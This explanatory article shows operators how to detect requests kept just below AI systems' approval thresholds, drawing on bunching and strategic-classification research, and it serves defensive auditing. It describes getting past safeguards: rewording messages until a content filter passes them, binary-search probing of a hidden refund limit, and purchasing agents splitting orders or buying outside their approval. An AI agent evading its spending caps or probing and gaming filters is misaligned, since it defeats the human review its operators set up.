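# Detecting requests kept just below an AI system's disclosed decision thresholds

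## Decision thresholds and the ways requests end up below them

Many automated systems have a decision threshold, a number beyond which they treat a request differently. An online shop may refund small sums automatically and have a person review large ones, and a moderation system may let a message through unless its harm score is too high. Organisations that deploy AI often rely on thresholds because they are an easy way to let software handle minor cases alone while a person decides the major ones. However, the people and programs that send requests can learn the threshold, and some will then adjust their requests to land on the side they prefer. The operator's log should contain traces of this, but many requests fall just under a threshold for innocent reasons, and telling the two apart takes some care.

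### A refund agent, a purchasing agent and a content filter

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent immediately pays any claim under $500 and sends claims of $500 or more to an employee, who may ask for photographs, call the courier or refuse. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses nearly the same rule in its worked example of a refund tool. The example's plain-English requirement is "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below $500, so the code rejects a claim for exactly $500 that the written requirement allows. Honest claims are often for round amounts, so an operator who puts the $500 claims on the wrong side of the threshold can create or hide a gap in the data by that mistake alone.

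An AI purchasing agent, by contrast, sends requests that are checked against a rule. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade, divides such a rule into a measure, a limit and an escalation path, which determines who receives a request over the limit. In one of its examples, a software agent may spend up to $20,000 per transaction on advertising. It proposes a $25,000 television purchase and must wait for a person to review it, and the person approves it on condition of weekly delivery reports. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper that proposes a governance model for autonomous agents, gives a similar example in which a $45,000 order exceeds a $10,000 limit and goes to the supply chain manager. Rijo points out that companies gave each role a spending ceiling long before software agents existed. "Requester" means whoever sends the request, human or software,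 so it covers both the shop's customer and the purchasing agent.

A content filter compares a score with a threshold. OpenAI's moderation models return a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, which expresses the model's confidence that a text or image belongs in that category. The developer decides what happens at each value. For example, a developer might block everything with a violence score of 0.8 or more. In OpenAI's own sample, a frame from a war film scores above that. A model computes the score from the words of a message, and the sender does not enter it.

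### Who controls the number

Economists call the measured quantity that determines treatment the "running variable". The term comes from regression discontinuity, a method that estimates the effect of, say, a scholarship by comparing students who just reached the qualifying mark with students who just missed it. The comparison is invalid if students can choose their side of the mark, so the method's users have had good reason to think about gaming.

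*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) defines two values of the running variable for each person. R is the value on record, and R₀ is the value it would have had without the programme. Manipulation has occurred whenever the two differ. If a customer would have claimed $530 without the $500 rule but enters $490, then R = 490 and R₀ = 530. Detection is difficult mostly because the log contains only R.

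McCrary also distinguishes complete manipulation, where a person fully controls the running variable, from partial manipulation, where the person has some control but chance affects it too. An employer fully controls its head count, so it can stop hiring at 14 staff to avoid a civil rights law that covers firms with 15 or more. A firm and a union have only partial control over a secret ballot, since both can campaign hard but neither can set the exact tally.

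Customers who request refunds type the amount themselves, so they can claim exactly $499.99. People have less precise control over a filter score. Writers who tone down a message to get past the filter lower their scores on average, but they cannot aim for exactly 0.79. Lee and Lemieux (2010) explain in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* that someone with only imprecise control has about the same probability of landing just above a cutoff as just below it. Many writers could therefore be gaming the filter without producing a cluster of scores just under 0.8, whereas the same number of customers gaming the refund agent would probably produce a visible cluster of claims in the $490s. Filter scores can also change when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model, which it plans to do continuously, and it warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating.

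The division between amounts and scores is not entirely firm, because a writer who cannot control any single score can come close to controlling the best of several. If the filter blocks a message, the writer can reword it and try again. If each rewording had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four got through would be 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. Rewordings of one message are not really independent, so the true figure could be lower.

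Knowing the formula matters even more. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studies a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Interviewers went door to door with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families at 47 or below qualified. After municipal officials got the algorithm, some time after July 1997, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47. The recorded scores mostly matched what the algorithm gives for the recorded answers, so it seems that cheats usually changed the answers rather than overwriting the score. Someone who had the formula could work out which answers would give a qualifying score. Camacho and Conover also identified municipalities where, in a given month, unusually many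 families had almost identical answers, and 97 per cent of those families scored below 47.

The person who gets a request below the threshold may not be the requester. Camacho and Conover list respondents, interviewers, data-entry staff and officials as people who could have altered a score. In the refund shop, it might be a sympathetic employee who fills in the claim form over the telephone.

### How requesters learn the threshold

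McCrary writes that manipulation can matter when people know the selection rule, want the treatment and have time to adjust. Customers nearly always want a quick refund, and online they have all the time they need, so the condition that varies is whether they know the threshold. Disclosure is any way requesters learn the threshold, whether or not the operator meant them to.

Some operators publish their thresholds. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* states that the company's filter sorts harmful content into four severity levels and blocks medium and high by default. Customers can change the setting, so an outsider who reads the page knows the default but has only a good guess at the threshold in force. Public bodies often have to publish their thresholds because they are part of the law. Rijo gives the example of the American micro-purchase threshold, below which an official may buy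 without competitive quotes. It began at $2,500 in 1994, and an August 2025 rule raised it to $15,000. Publication also helps honest requesters, so wanting to prevent gaming does not by itself justify secrecy.

People could also learn the shop's $500 limit unofficially. For *Return to sender*, Button, Cross and colleagues collected 494,267 posts up to December 2024 from two cybercrime forums and the Telegram channels around them, where people discuss refund fraud. Employees of retailers and couriers sometimes leak what they know of a retailer's policies, although the posts rarely mentioned such insiders. In much of the traffic, users shared what they had learned by trial and error. They named a shop, asked what its limit was, and got answers from others who had tried, so one person's failed claim could save the next person the attempt.

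It is also hearsay. A forum's figure for a shop's limit may be outdated or may have been wrong from the start. If so, claims could cluster just below a number that triggers nothing at the shop. The evidence comes from people who sought out a refund-fraud forum, so it shows that limits circulate but not how many ordinary customers know any of them.

### What requesters do with it

A customer who knows about the $500 has several ways to use the knowledge. Shading means lowering one request so that it falls below the threshold: the customer with $530 of damaged goods claims $490, and gives up $40 to avoid the employee. Splitting means dividing one request into several that each fall below: a $900 claim for a camera and a lens from the same order turns into two claims of $450. (Structuring is the legal term for arranging cash transactions in order to evade a reporting requirement, and splitting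 a deposit is the familiar way of doing it.)

Splitting a request gets around any rule that evaluates requests one at a time. In Amazon's documentation, the outcome depends on the requester, the action, the resource and the details of that one call, and the $500 condition includes no running total. Rijo notes that a threshold can apply to a cumulative total instead of a single transaction. That would catch the camera and lens claims if both came from one account.

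Customers can also invent a claim and choose its size. Someone whose parcel arrived intact might report it missing, choosing a $480 order because the agent pays that much without further review. An invented claim does not fit easily into McCrary's scheme. It has no meaningful R₀ because there is no larger honest claim behind it, and if an employee had read every claim, the customer might not have made one at all.

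Probing means sending many similar requests to learn where an undisclosed threshold lies. Suppose the shop keeps its rule secret, and a program with many accounts files a claim for $500 and waits to see whether the money arrives at once. If it does, the next claim is for $750, and if it does not, for $250. Each result halves the range where the threshold could be, so ten claims narrow a range of $1,000 to less than a dollar. Some of these claims exceed the threshold, so a prober, unlike a customer who shades, leaves requests on both sides of it.

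### Coincidence, compliance and evasion

Most claims under $500 have nothing to do with the rule. Shops often price things at $499, and a customer who returns a $499 phone claims $499. Coincidence covers every request that would have had the same value without the threshold (R = R₀).

Drivers who keep their speed just under the limit have changed their behaviour because of a threshold, which is the purpose of the limit. Similarly, if a $20,000 cap is meant to restrain spending, a purchasing agent that haggles a seller down from $20,800 to $19,900 is complying with it. An agent that books a $25,000 purchase as two of $12,500 is evading the cap, because each recorded amount is under $20,000 but the total spending is unchanged. A useful test is whether the thing the operator cares about changed along with the recorded number.

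Judging a request below a threshold requires knowing what the operator cares about, which may be more than the amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. An agent that accepts a cheaper quote from another seller stays under the card's limit but exceeds its authority, because the approval doesn't cover that seller.

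Shading is hard to judge because legitimate and abusive requests can look the same. Suppose two customers each planned to claim $530 but enter $490. One has $530 of broken goods and would rather have $490 today than wait for the employee, so the shop pays less than it owes. The other customer's goods are fine, and the employee would have found that out. A histogram of claims by amount treats the two identically, since each adds one claim to the bar at $490 and removes one from the bar at $530. The filter has the same problem, since a novelist who cuts a gory paragraph and a writer who swaps the violent words for code words both lower their scores.

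McCrary's definition of manipulation does not separate evasion from other responses to a threshold. It does not need to for his purpose, since either can spoil a comparison across the cutoff. A study of the running variable, here the amount requested, can therefore at best distinguish coincidence from a response to the threshold. To establish evasion, the operator needs some other fact, such as whether a camera reported as broken was actually broken or whether two claims refer to one order.

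Compliance is even harder to tell from evasion when the requester is software. An agent built as *Think Before You Act* proposes may revise a forbidden action until it complies. In one scenario it replaces an unverified supplier with a verified one, which is clearly compliance. The $45,000 order went to the manager because no such revision could bring it within the rules. An agent with the same freedom to revise a $10,400 order might well bring it within the rules by reducing the quantity or splitting the order in two, without being told to evade anything.

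### The order of work

An operator who suspects evasion does best to predict how each kind of behaviour would change the distribution of requests before looking at the data, because almost any histogram looks suspicious to someone who has already settled on a culprit. The operator then prepares the log, which includes deciding details such as whether a claim of exactly $500 counts as below a $500 threshold. The next step is to estimate how many requests have moved below the threshold and test whether chance could account for a number that large. If it could not, the operator still has to confirm that the threshold is the cause, because a shop that sells many $499 telephones would also produce a cluster of claims just below $500.

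The next step after examining the distribution is to link requests that belong together, like the camera and the lens, and then judge individual requesters. A cluster just below the threshold in the overall distribution is weak evidence against any one requester. Revising the rule comes last, because the right revision depends on how much evasion there is and of what kind. A cumulative limit would help with splitting, for example, but not with a single invented claim for $480.

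## How requesters respond to a known threshold

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their observable features in response to the rule. Its basic model is a Stackelberg game, in which the operator first commits to a rule, and each requester then sees the rule and decides whether changing the request is worth the trouble. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) used this kind of game to study spam filters, whose opponents rewrite their messages once the filter is running. They also mention card fraudsters, who choose how much to charge per transaction and per day to avoid triggering the card company's alerts.

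### The best response

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the model the form that most later work has adopted. A requester who starts with request x sends

Δ(x) = argmax over y of [ f(y) − c(x, y) ]

In this formula, y stands for any request the requester could send instead. The operator's decision, f(y), equals 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y. "Argmax" means the y that makes the bracket as large as possible. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so the requester changes the request only if the lowest-cost alternative the operator would accept has a cost below 2. If the cost is exactly 2, Hardt and colleagues assume the requester leaves the request unchanged.

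Changing a request to get past a threshold can make it less useful to the requester, even when the change costs no money. In an experiment with spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues assumed that spammers would be reluctant to remove a link to malware, because the message is pointless without it. A writer who tones down a message to pass a content filter similarly loses part of what the message was meant to convey.

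For the refund agent, everything can be in dollars. Let R₀ be the amount the customer would have claimed without the $500 rule, r any amount the customer might enter, and v the value to the customer of skipping the employee's review. Let A(r) equal 1 if r is under $500 and 0 otherwise. A customer who only ever lowers a claim then enters

R = argmax over r ≤ R₀ of [ v × A(r) − (R₀ − r) ]

Customers whose claims are already under $500 don't change them. Customers with claims of $500 or more lose the least money while avoiding review if they ask for $499.99. They do this if the amount they give up, R₀ − 499.99, is less than v, the value to them of avoiding review. If v is $20, a customer with $510 of damage gives up $10.01 and comes out $9.99 ahead, while a customer with $530 of damage would have to give up $30.01 and so claims the full amount. Claims from $500 to about $520 are therefore submitted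 at $499.99.

The $20 covers everything the customer hopes to avoid, including the photographs, the wait and the chance of an unfair refusal. If the employee wrongly refuses one honest claim in fifty, that risk alone costs $10.20 on a $510 claim. Someone with a false claim has far more to avoid. A customer who planned to claim $900 for undamaged goods, but expects the employee to find out, does better to claim $499.99, which is sure to be paid. Honest customers should therefore shade only claims slightly above the threshold, while dishonest customers could shade much larger ones.

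### When customers value speed differently

Suppose that without the rule the shop would receive ten claims a year in each one-dollar range around $500. If every customer has a v of $20, customers will lower about 200 claims from between $500 and $520 to just under $500. Including the ten or so that would have been there anyway, the log will contain about 210 claims between $499 and $500.

Real customers differ, so suppose instead that v is spread evenly between $0 and $40. A customer with $510 of damage shades only if v exceeds $10, which is true of three quarters of customers. At $530 only a quarter shade, and at $540 nobody does. The missing claims form a triangle that is tallest at the threshold and shrinks to nothing at $540. Its area is half of 40 × 10, or 200 claims, the same as before.

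The two totals agree because the average v is $20 in both cases. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* derives the general result for income tax in Pakistan, where a person's tax bill jumped at certain incomes. The excess mass is approximately the counterfactual density at the threshold times the average distance people are willing to move. Waseem also shows that the missing mass is generally triangular, because the benefit of moving shrinks as the distance grows.

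Waseem points out that a triangle of missing claims leaves no dip when the counterfactual distribution falls steeply, because the observed distribution then falls from the threshold onwards. Large refund claims are probably rarer than small ones in most shops, so an operator who looks only for a dip above $500 could miss a good deal of shading.

Many customers will not know the rule. If one in five knows it and values skipping review at $20, only 40 claims move. The same number would move if everyone knew the rule and valued skipping review at $4. Both cases produce the same bar below the threshold but differ above it. In the first, the range from $500 to $520 loses a fifth of its claims. In the second, the range from $500 to $504 is empty and claims above $504 are unchanged.

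Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used this difference on Pakistani tax records. Each jump in the tax bill created a range of incomes just above it where people could have taken home more by working and earning slightly less. Nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust freely would have stayed there. Yet about 90 per cent of the wage earners in those ranges did not respond, and neither did 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed, who have more freedom over the income they report. The shop's threshold could likewise have a strong effect on those who respond to it while most people near it do nothing.

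### Splitting and inventing

Shading moves each claim from above the threshold to below it, so the excess mass equals the missing mass. Splitting breaks this equality. A customer who splits a $900 claim into two of $450 removes one claim above the threshold and adds two below it. A $1,400 claim needs at least three parts, so splitting it adds at least three.

Shading loses a customer more money the further a claim lies above $500, whereas a second claim form takes about the same effort for a $550 order as for a $950 one. Suppose a customer values the effort of a second form at $8 and v is $20. Under the formula, the customer does best to shade claims up to about $508 and split anything between that and $1,000. Splitting can therefore remove claims far above the threshold, where no honest customer would give up enough money to shade. A customer with a single $700 phone has nothing to split,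 so the missing claims should mostly be for orders with several items. A second request may take a software agent almost no effort, so it would probably split wherever it could.

When a customer splits a claim, the parts need not be close to $500. Splitting a $600 claim in half gives two claims of $300, and separate claims for the camera and lens are for whatever each cost. A customer might instead split a $700 claim into $499 and $201, which puts one part just below the threshold and the other among the shop's ordinary claims. An operator who counts only claims between $475 and $500 would find one extra claim there, with nothing to distinguish it from shading. Splitting does add claims below $500, but they are spread thinly over the whole range.

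An invented claim adds one request below the threshold and removes none above it. The customer chooses its size by a slightly different calculation, because claiming less loses them only the money itself. Suppose a false claim over $500 has a one in five chance of getting past the employee. It would then have to exceed about $2,500 to be worth more, on average, than a certain $499.99. Most customers who invent claims would therefore stay just below the threshold, if they had a suitable order to complain about. One who suspects that the shop watches claims in the $490s might ask for $430 instead.

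Inventing claims leaves no missing mass only if these customers would otherwise have claimed nothing, as they might if an employee read every claim. Having an employee read every claim is usually the relevant comparison for a shop deciding what its fast lane costs. If the agent instead paid every claim at once, whatever its size, the same person might have invented a claim for $800, and the rule would only have made a false claim smaller. A customer with $300 of real damage who claims $499 also adds to the excess just below $500, but leaves a gap at $300, where nobody would look for it.

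Some requesters drop a request rather than reduce it to fit under the threshold. A purchasing agent whose limit is $20,000 may abandon a $25,000 television campaign because approval would take too long and a smaller campaign would be useless. Economists call this an extensive response. It leaves fewer requests above the threshold without adding any below it. Waseem argues that this response should be negligible just above a threshold, where requesters lose almost nothing by moving below it, and should matter only further up.

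| Behaviour | Requests removed above the threshold | Requests added below it | Total amount requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading | 1 | 1 | Falls slightly |
| Splitting into k parts | 1 | k | Unchanged |
| Inventing | 0 | 1 | Rises by the whole claim |
| Giving up | 1 | 0 | Falls by the whole claim |

A real log mixes all four responses. If 200 customers shade, 50 split a claim in two and 80 invent one, the shop gains 380 claims below the threshold and loses 250 above it. The difference of 130 is the number of splits plus the number of inventions, minus the number of customers who gave up. The operator cannot tell from this difference how many claims were split. Even an equal gain and loss would not prove that everyone shaded, because 50 customers who gave up would exactly offset 50 who split. The standard estimation method in tax research assumes that the gain and loss are equal, which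 suits shading but not a log with many split or invented claims.

### Why the cluster spreads out

Every customer who shades in the textbook model claims exactly $499.99. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this result. If requesters know the rule, control their request perfectly and maximise their own benefit, then either nobody moves or the distribution has a break at the threshold, with an empty stretch on the unfavourable side. Differences in cost between requesters do not remove the break, because they affect who moves, not where they move to. The stretch is empty only if everyone values acceptance by at least some positive minimum. In the example with v spread down to zero, a few claims remain at every amount above $500. If requesters can settle for a nearly best response, the spike is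 blurred, but everyone who moves still reaches the favourable side.

Real distributions often show no break at a known threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for their best loans, yet the distribution was smooth there. Restaurants on Yelp gain customers when their average rating rounds up to the next half star, but the ratings showed no significant break at the rounding points. Neither example shows that people tried to game the threshold and missed, because lenders used other information and different cutoffs, and perhaps few restaurants bought fake reviews.

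The better evidence comes from New York's high school exit exams. Before 2012, scores clustered just above the pass marks because teachers graded the exams and raised some failing scores to passing. The clusters disappeared after reforms took that power from teachers, although students wanted to pass as much as ever. Teachers could set a score exactly, while students could only study harder. A customer who types in a refund amount has exact control, as the teachers did, but a writer facing a content filter can only influence the score, as the students could.

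People who know a decision rule can still respond to it inaccurately. In a field experiment in Kenya that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe, an app paid participants if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, while those who didn't see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

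Jagadeesan and colleagues model such errors as noisy response, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose the limit is $500 and three customers each have $510 of damage and a v of $20. The first believes the limit is $495, gives up about $15 and claims $494.99. The second believes it is $485, would have to give up about $25 to get under it, and claims the full $510 instead. The third believes it is $515 and also claims $510, expecting to be paid at once. Errors like these spread the cluster over a wider range of amounts below $500 and leave some claims above $500 that the textbook model would predict below it.

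Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, studied people who misjudge how much each feature counts towards a score. These people may change too little to qualify, change more than they need to, change when it makes no difference, or do nothing when a change would have worked. In the paper's user study, participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, and did so more as the scoring formula became more complicated. These misjudgments matter more for filters than for refunds, because someone claiming a refund has only one number to get right.

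Customers can also respond to a rule that no longer exists. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses requesters who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted mixture of past ones. If the shop raised its limit from $400 to $500, and customers gave the old limit three times the weight of the new one, they would aim below $425, even though the shop never set its limit there.

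Imperfect control spreads the cluster even when everyone knows the rule. Sahoo and Wager, in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, let each requester choose a target, to which chance then adds an error. For a filter that blocks high scores, a version of their formula has the writer maximise

v × G(s − x) − c(x₀, x)

where x₀ is the score of the unedited message, x the score the writer aims for, s the filter's threshold, and G(s − x) the probability that the error is small enough for the message to pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.05. A writer who aims for 0.79 gets through about 58 per cent of the time, one who aims for 0.75 about 84 per cent, and one who aims for 0.70 about 98 per cent. The writer therefore has a reason to leave a margin, and how much of one depends on how much each further edit harms the message. Sahoo and Wager show that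 with enough noise the best target changes smoothly with the threshold. Scores end up lower over a broad range, with no spike at 0.79.

Refund customers have less noise to deal with, but they may have only a few amounts to choose from. If the form asks for item prices, a customer who returns headphones for $300, a case for $150 and a cable for $80 can drop the cable and claim $450, the closest available amount below a $500 threshold. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models taxpayers this way. Each has an ideal income but must choose from scattered opportunities around it, and one parameter, the average distance between opportunities, determines how far the cluster spreads. Where the tax bill jumps, the model predicts a spread-out excess of taxpayers below the threshold and fewer than usual, but still some, in a range above it. In South African data,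 small businesses that paid a tax professional clustered more tightly than those that did not. Seasoned refund fraudsters may likewise cluster more tightly than ordinary customers.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds a model on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and risks. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If giving up a dollar of refund feels like giving up two, a customer with a v of $20 understates damage only up to about $510, and the number of missing claims falls from 200 to 100. The model also allows people to misjudge probabilities and overshoot. A customer with $530 of damage who claims $490 instead of $499.99 gives up $9.99 needlessly under the textbook model, but may want to be safe. Loss aversion should have little effect on people who invent claims, because they have no rightful refund to lose.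 It could therefore make the cluster smaller and increase the share of invented claims in it.

Requesters may also take advice from a language model. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, such as hiring and loan applications, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advise them on where to put their effort. The models did not see the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the textbook response in most settings, and GPT-5's did better in two of them, but it varied more between individuals and spread effort more evenly. The simulation did not test keeping a single number below a limit, but it suggests that requesters with such advisers could respond effectively to an undisclosed rule, though with more scattered responses than the textbook's. An agent that knows the $500 figure and fills in the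 claim form itself has no such reason to scatter, and would probably produce the sharpest spike of all.

### Notches and kinks

All of this assumes an abrupt change at the threshold. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of incentive that make people cluster. At a notch, the amount a person gets or pays changes abruptly, while at a kink only the rate changes. The $500 rule is a notch because a customer who claims $500 instead of $499.99 gains one cent but faces a review they would give up $20 to avoid.

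A service that sells access to an AI model could have either a kink or a notch. If it charges one cent per call for the first 10,000 calls each month and two cents for each call after that, the bill has a kink at 10,000. If it suspends every account that reaches 10,001 calls until a person reviews it, the customer faces a notch.

Kinks and notches leave different patterns in usage. At the kink, a user who would have made 10,300 calls may stop at 10,000 because the last 300 are worth more than one cent each but less than two. A user who would have made 15,000 also cuts back, to perhaps 14,000. Accounts cluster at 10,000, but heavier users move down into the range just above it, so there is no gap. At the notch, heavy users have no reason to cut back once they have accepted the review, so the range just above 10,000 stays thin. A kink in the other direction, such as a bulk discount, thins out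 the accounts around it without producing a cluster. As Kleven and Waseem put it, a kink can create a cluster or a hole, but not both.

In Anagol and colleagues' model, people who cannot hit their target exactly form a symmetrical, tent-shaped cluster around a kink and a lopsided cluster around a notch. An operator can therefore learn something from the cluster's shape, even without a clean spike.

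Notches also provoke much stronger responses. A kink affects only people who respond to the tax rate, and they gain little by moving a short distance. At a notch, a tiny change in earnings secures the whole benefit, so Waseem's model predicts clustering there even among people who would not change their earnings in response to the rate. A 2008 reform in Pakistan provided a test by letting wage earners choose between the old schedule and an alternative with kinks. For anyone minimising tax, this replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that the clusters and the missing mass at the old notches disappeared, and that any clusters at the new kinks were too small to distinguish from chance.

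Most approval thresholds are notches, because a person reviews the whole request and not just the part above the limit. The purchasing agent's $20,000 cap and a filter that blocks a message outright both work this way. The pattern to look for is therefore lopsided, with extra requests below the threshold and, if requesters are shading, a shortage above it.

Requesters respond to the rule as they understand it. Anagol and colleagues found that South African taxpayers treated the income at which tax first became due as a notch, although the bill there starts from zero and rises gradually. Some may have wanted to avoid the nuisance of paying at all, and others may have thought that the new rate applied to all their income. Users of the AI service could make the same mistake and believe that the 10,001st call doubles the price of the previous 10,000. Their accounts would then cluster just below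 the limit, although the 10,001st call actually costs only a cent more than each earlier one.

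## Preparing the request log

Missing records can make claims appear to cluster below $500 and thin out above it, even when every customer is honest. Gaps in the log do little harm if they are unrelated to the amount. If the shop loses one claim in ten at random, every bar of the histogram shrinks by about a tenth and the overall shape stays about the same. Losing claims mainly on one side of $500, however, creates a step at the threshold.

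### Refused, abandoned and retried requests

Suppose that no customer knows the rule and that the shop receives ten claims in every one-dollar range, so 250 fall between $475 and $500 and 250 between $500 and $525. The employee refuses 40 per cent of the claims sent for review. If the shop builds its log from payments, the log will contain 250 claims from the lower range and 150 from the upper. An analyst who used the upper range to predict the lower one would expect about 150 claims there and report a false excess of about 100. One clue that refusals are responsible is that they thin out claims of every size the employee reviews, while shading empties only a limited range above $500.

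Scientific journals have the same problem with p-values, which are conventionally called significant below 0.05. *P-values* (2016) distinguishes p-hacking, where researchers rework an analysis until the result is significant, from selective reporting, where sound but non-significant results never appear. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) models journals that publish every significant result and one in ten of the others. That policy alone would make the number of published results drop tenfold just above 0.05. The shop can avoid the problem by logging refusals. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving AI agents access to tools, lists an outcome (success, denied or failed) and a reason code for each denial among its minimum fields.

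Customers who learn that an employee will review their claim may close the form, and a log of submitted claims would miss them, so abandoned drafts are worth keeping. Drafts can also show how the rule changed a claim. If a customer types $530, sees the notice about review, goes back and submits $490, the $530 draft is close to a direct record of R₀, the amount the customer would have claimed without the rule. One such change may be a corrected typing error, but many changes from above $500 to below it, with few in the other direction, would be much harder to explain innocently.

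Retries add requests that nobody meant as separate claims. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulates software agents that make payments. About 20 per cent of the payments fail, the agents retry 70 per cent of the failures, and 65 per cent of the retries carry a new identifier, so the system treats them as new payments. This produces about 92 duplicates per 1,000 original payments. Duplicates spread over all amounts would barely change the histogram, but one agent that sends the same $499.99 claim forty times looks like forty customers. The shop should give all attempts at one claim a common identifier and count them once, but keep every attempt in the log, because a burst of near-identical requests may be probing.

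Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log cannot show events that the system never recorded, and proposes comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. The shop's bank can confirm payments, but refused claims never reach the bank, so the shop also needs a record such as the web server's count of submitted forms.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that saves each decision about an agent's action before announcing it. Over 155,946 requests, with crashes and other faults injected, no announced decision was missing from the log. A version that announced decisions before they were safely on disk lost seven, and the log still passed its tamper check. Seven random losses would not meaningfully change a histogram. For an operator looking for gaming, a more serious problem is that each server process in Shaw's system rejects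 further requests without recording them once it is handling 64. A program that floods the system with claims to find the threshold could reach this limit, and some of its claims would then be missing from the log.

### What each entry should contain

Each entry needs the exact amount or score. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agent authorisation lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action but not its details. A log that met this minimum could record that an agent asked for a refund without recording the amount. For the content filter, OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag along with the scores, but the flag alone cannot show whether messages cluster at 0.79. Scores of 0 also need a label when the model did not assess the category. For example, an image sent without text gets 0 in every text-only category, such as harassment.

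The entry should also identify the threshold and the model version in force. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (Lu, Wang and Xie, 2024) describes a public health insurance scheme in China that stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's yearly spending reached a cap of 600 yuan in 2011 and 800 yuan in 2012. Patients clustered at each year's cap. If the two years were pooled without dates, an analyst would see two weaker clusters and could not tell which patients had faced which cap.

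Thresholds can also differ between requesters. Srivastava and Paul set each simulated agent's limit between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so a payment that exceeds one agent's limit can be ordinary for another. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, notes that a researcher who knows each person's threshold can subtract it from that person's amount. A $390 request under a $400 limit and a $19,990 request under a $20,000 limit both become −$10, so the analyst can put them in one histogram.

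The operator should write down when requesters could first have known the threshold, whether from a help page, a leak or a forum post, because earlier requests are the best available evidence of how people behave without that knowledge. For a new rule, the operator can collect better evidence by first running it in something like the observing mode in Shaw's system, which records what the rule would have decided but lets the action go ahead. A shop that ran its $500 rule this way for a month, without telling anyone, would have a month of claims that the rule could not have influenced.

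When software acts for people, a requester's identity includes at least the agent and the account. If the shop records only the agent, thousands of customers who use the same shopping assistant look like one requester, and if it records only the account, it cannot see that one program operates fifty accounts. OpenPort's fields cover the application, its credential and the user it acts for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the chain of delegation at the time of the call.

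Finally, the log needs a marker that links requests made for the same purpose. Srivastava and Paul give each intention its own fingerprint, because otherwise a duplicate payment for one purchase looks the same as two purchases of the same item. Agent payment systems rarely record even a session identifier, so an operator may have to add the marker. The refund shop could use the order number, which has the advantage that the customer does not choose it.

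### What to count

The camera and lens claims from the first section appear as two ordinary $450 claims in a histogram of individual requests. Grouping requests by purpose, with one total per order, combines them into a single $900 claim. Totals per account per day would also catch a customer who split a claim across two orders, but they would combine unrelated claims and miss a customer who filed the second claim the next day.

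It makes sense to begin with the unit the rule uses. The Chinese cap applied to a patient's yearly spending, so Lu and colleagues added up each patient's visits. The average visit cost around 120 yuan, so a histogram of single visits would have shown nothing unusual at 800 yuan. The shop's rule applies to single requests, so a histogram of requests should reveal shading, while totals per order should reveal splitting.

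Mixing different groups of requesters can create a step at the threshold. Suppose the shop sells electronics at all prices but no clothing above $495. Clothing then adds claims below $500 and none above, so the combined count drops at $500 even if the rule has no effect on claims. Mixing can also hide differences in how groups respond to a threshold. Lu and colleagues estimated how far above the cap patients would have spent had they not cut back to it. The largest distance was 194 yuan for patients aged 16 to 54 and 161 yuan for those aged 55 and over, so the pooled figure of 174 yuan describes neither group. Separate histograms for customers and software agents, and for each type of product, avoid both problems but leave fewer claims in each histogram.

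One busy requester can also dominate a log. In the real payment data behind Srivastava and Paul's simulation, one of six agents made 81.6 per cent of the payments. A cluster in such data might reflect how a single program behaves, so the shop should count the accounts in each bin as well as the claims.

### Bin width and coarse scores

A histogram must have a bin edge exactly at the threshold. If the threshold is $500 and a bin runs from $490 to $510, a claim lowered from $505 to $499.99 stays in the same bin, so the histogram doesn't show the change. Claims for exactly $500 belong in the upper bin.

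A one-dollar bin catches people who claim $499.99 but misses anyone who leaves a margin and asks for $485. A $100 bin catches both but mixes them with many ordinary claims. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) warns that a count within a bin is not automatically a sign of behaviour, and recommends trying several widths that the analyst can justify. The shop should choose these widths before seeing the results, because someone who tries every width can usually find one that shows a spike. The shop should still log amounts to the cent. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) found that McCrary's original density test, which checks for a jump in the number of observations at the threshold, had a much smaller effective sample than a newer test because it binned the data first.

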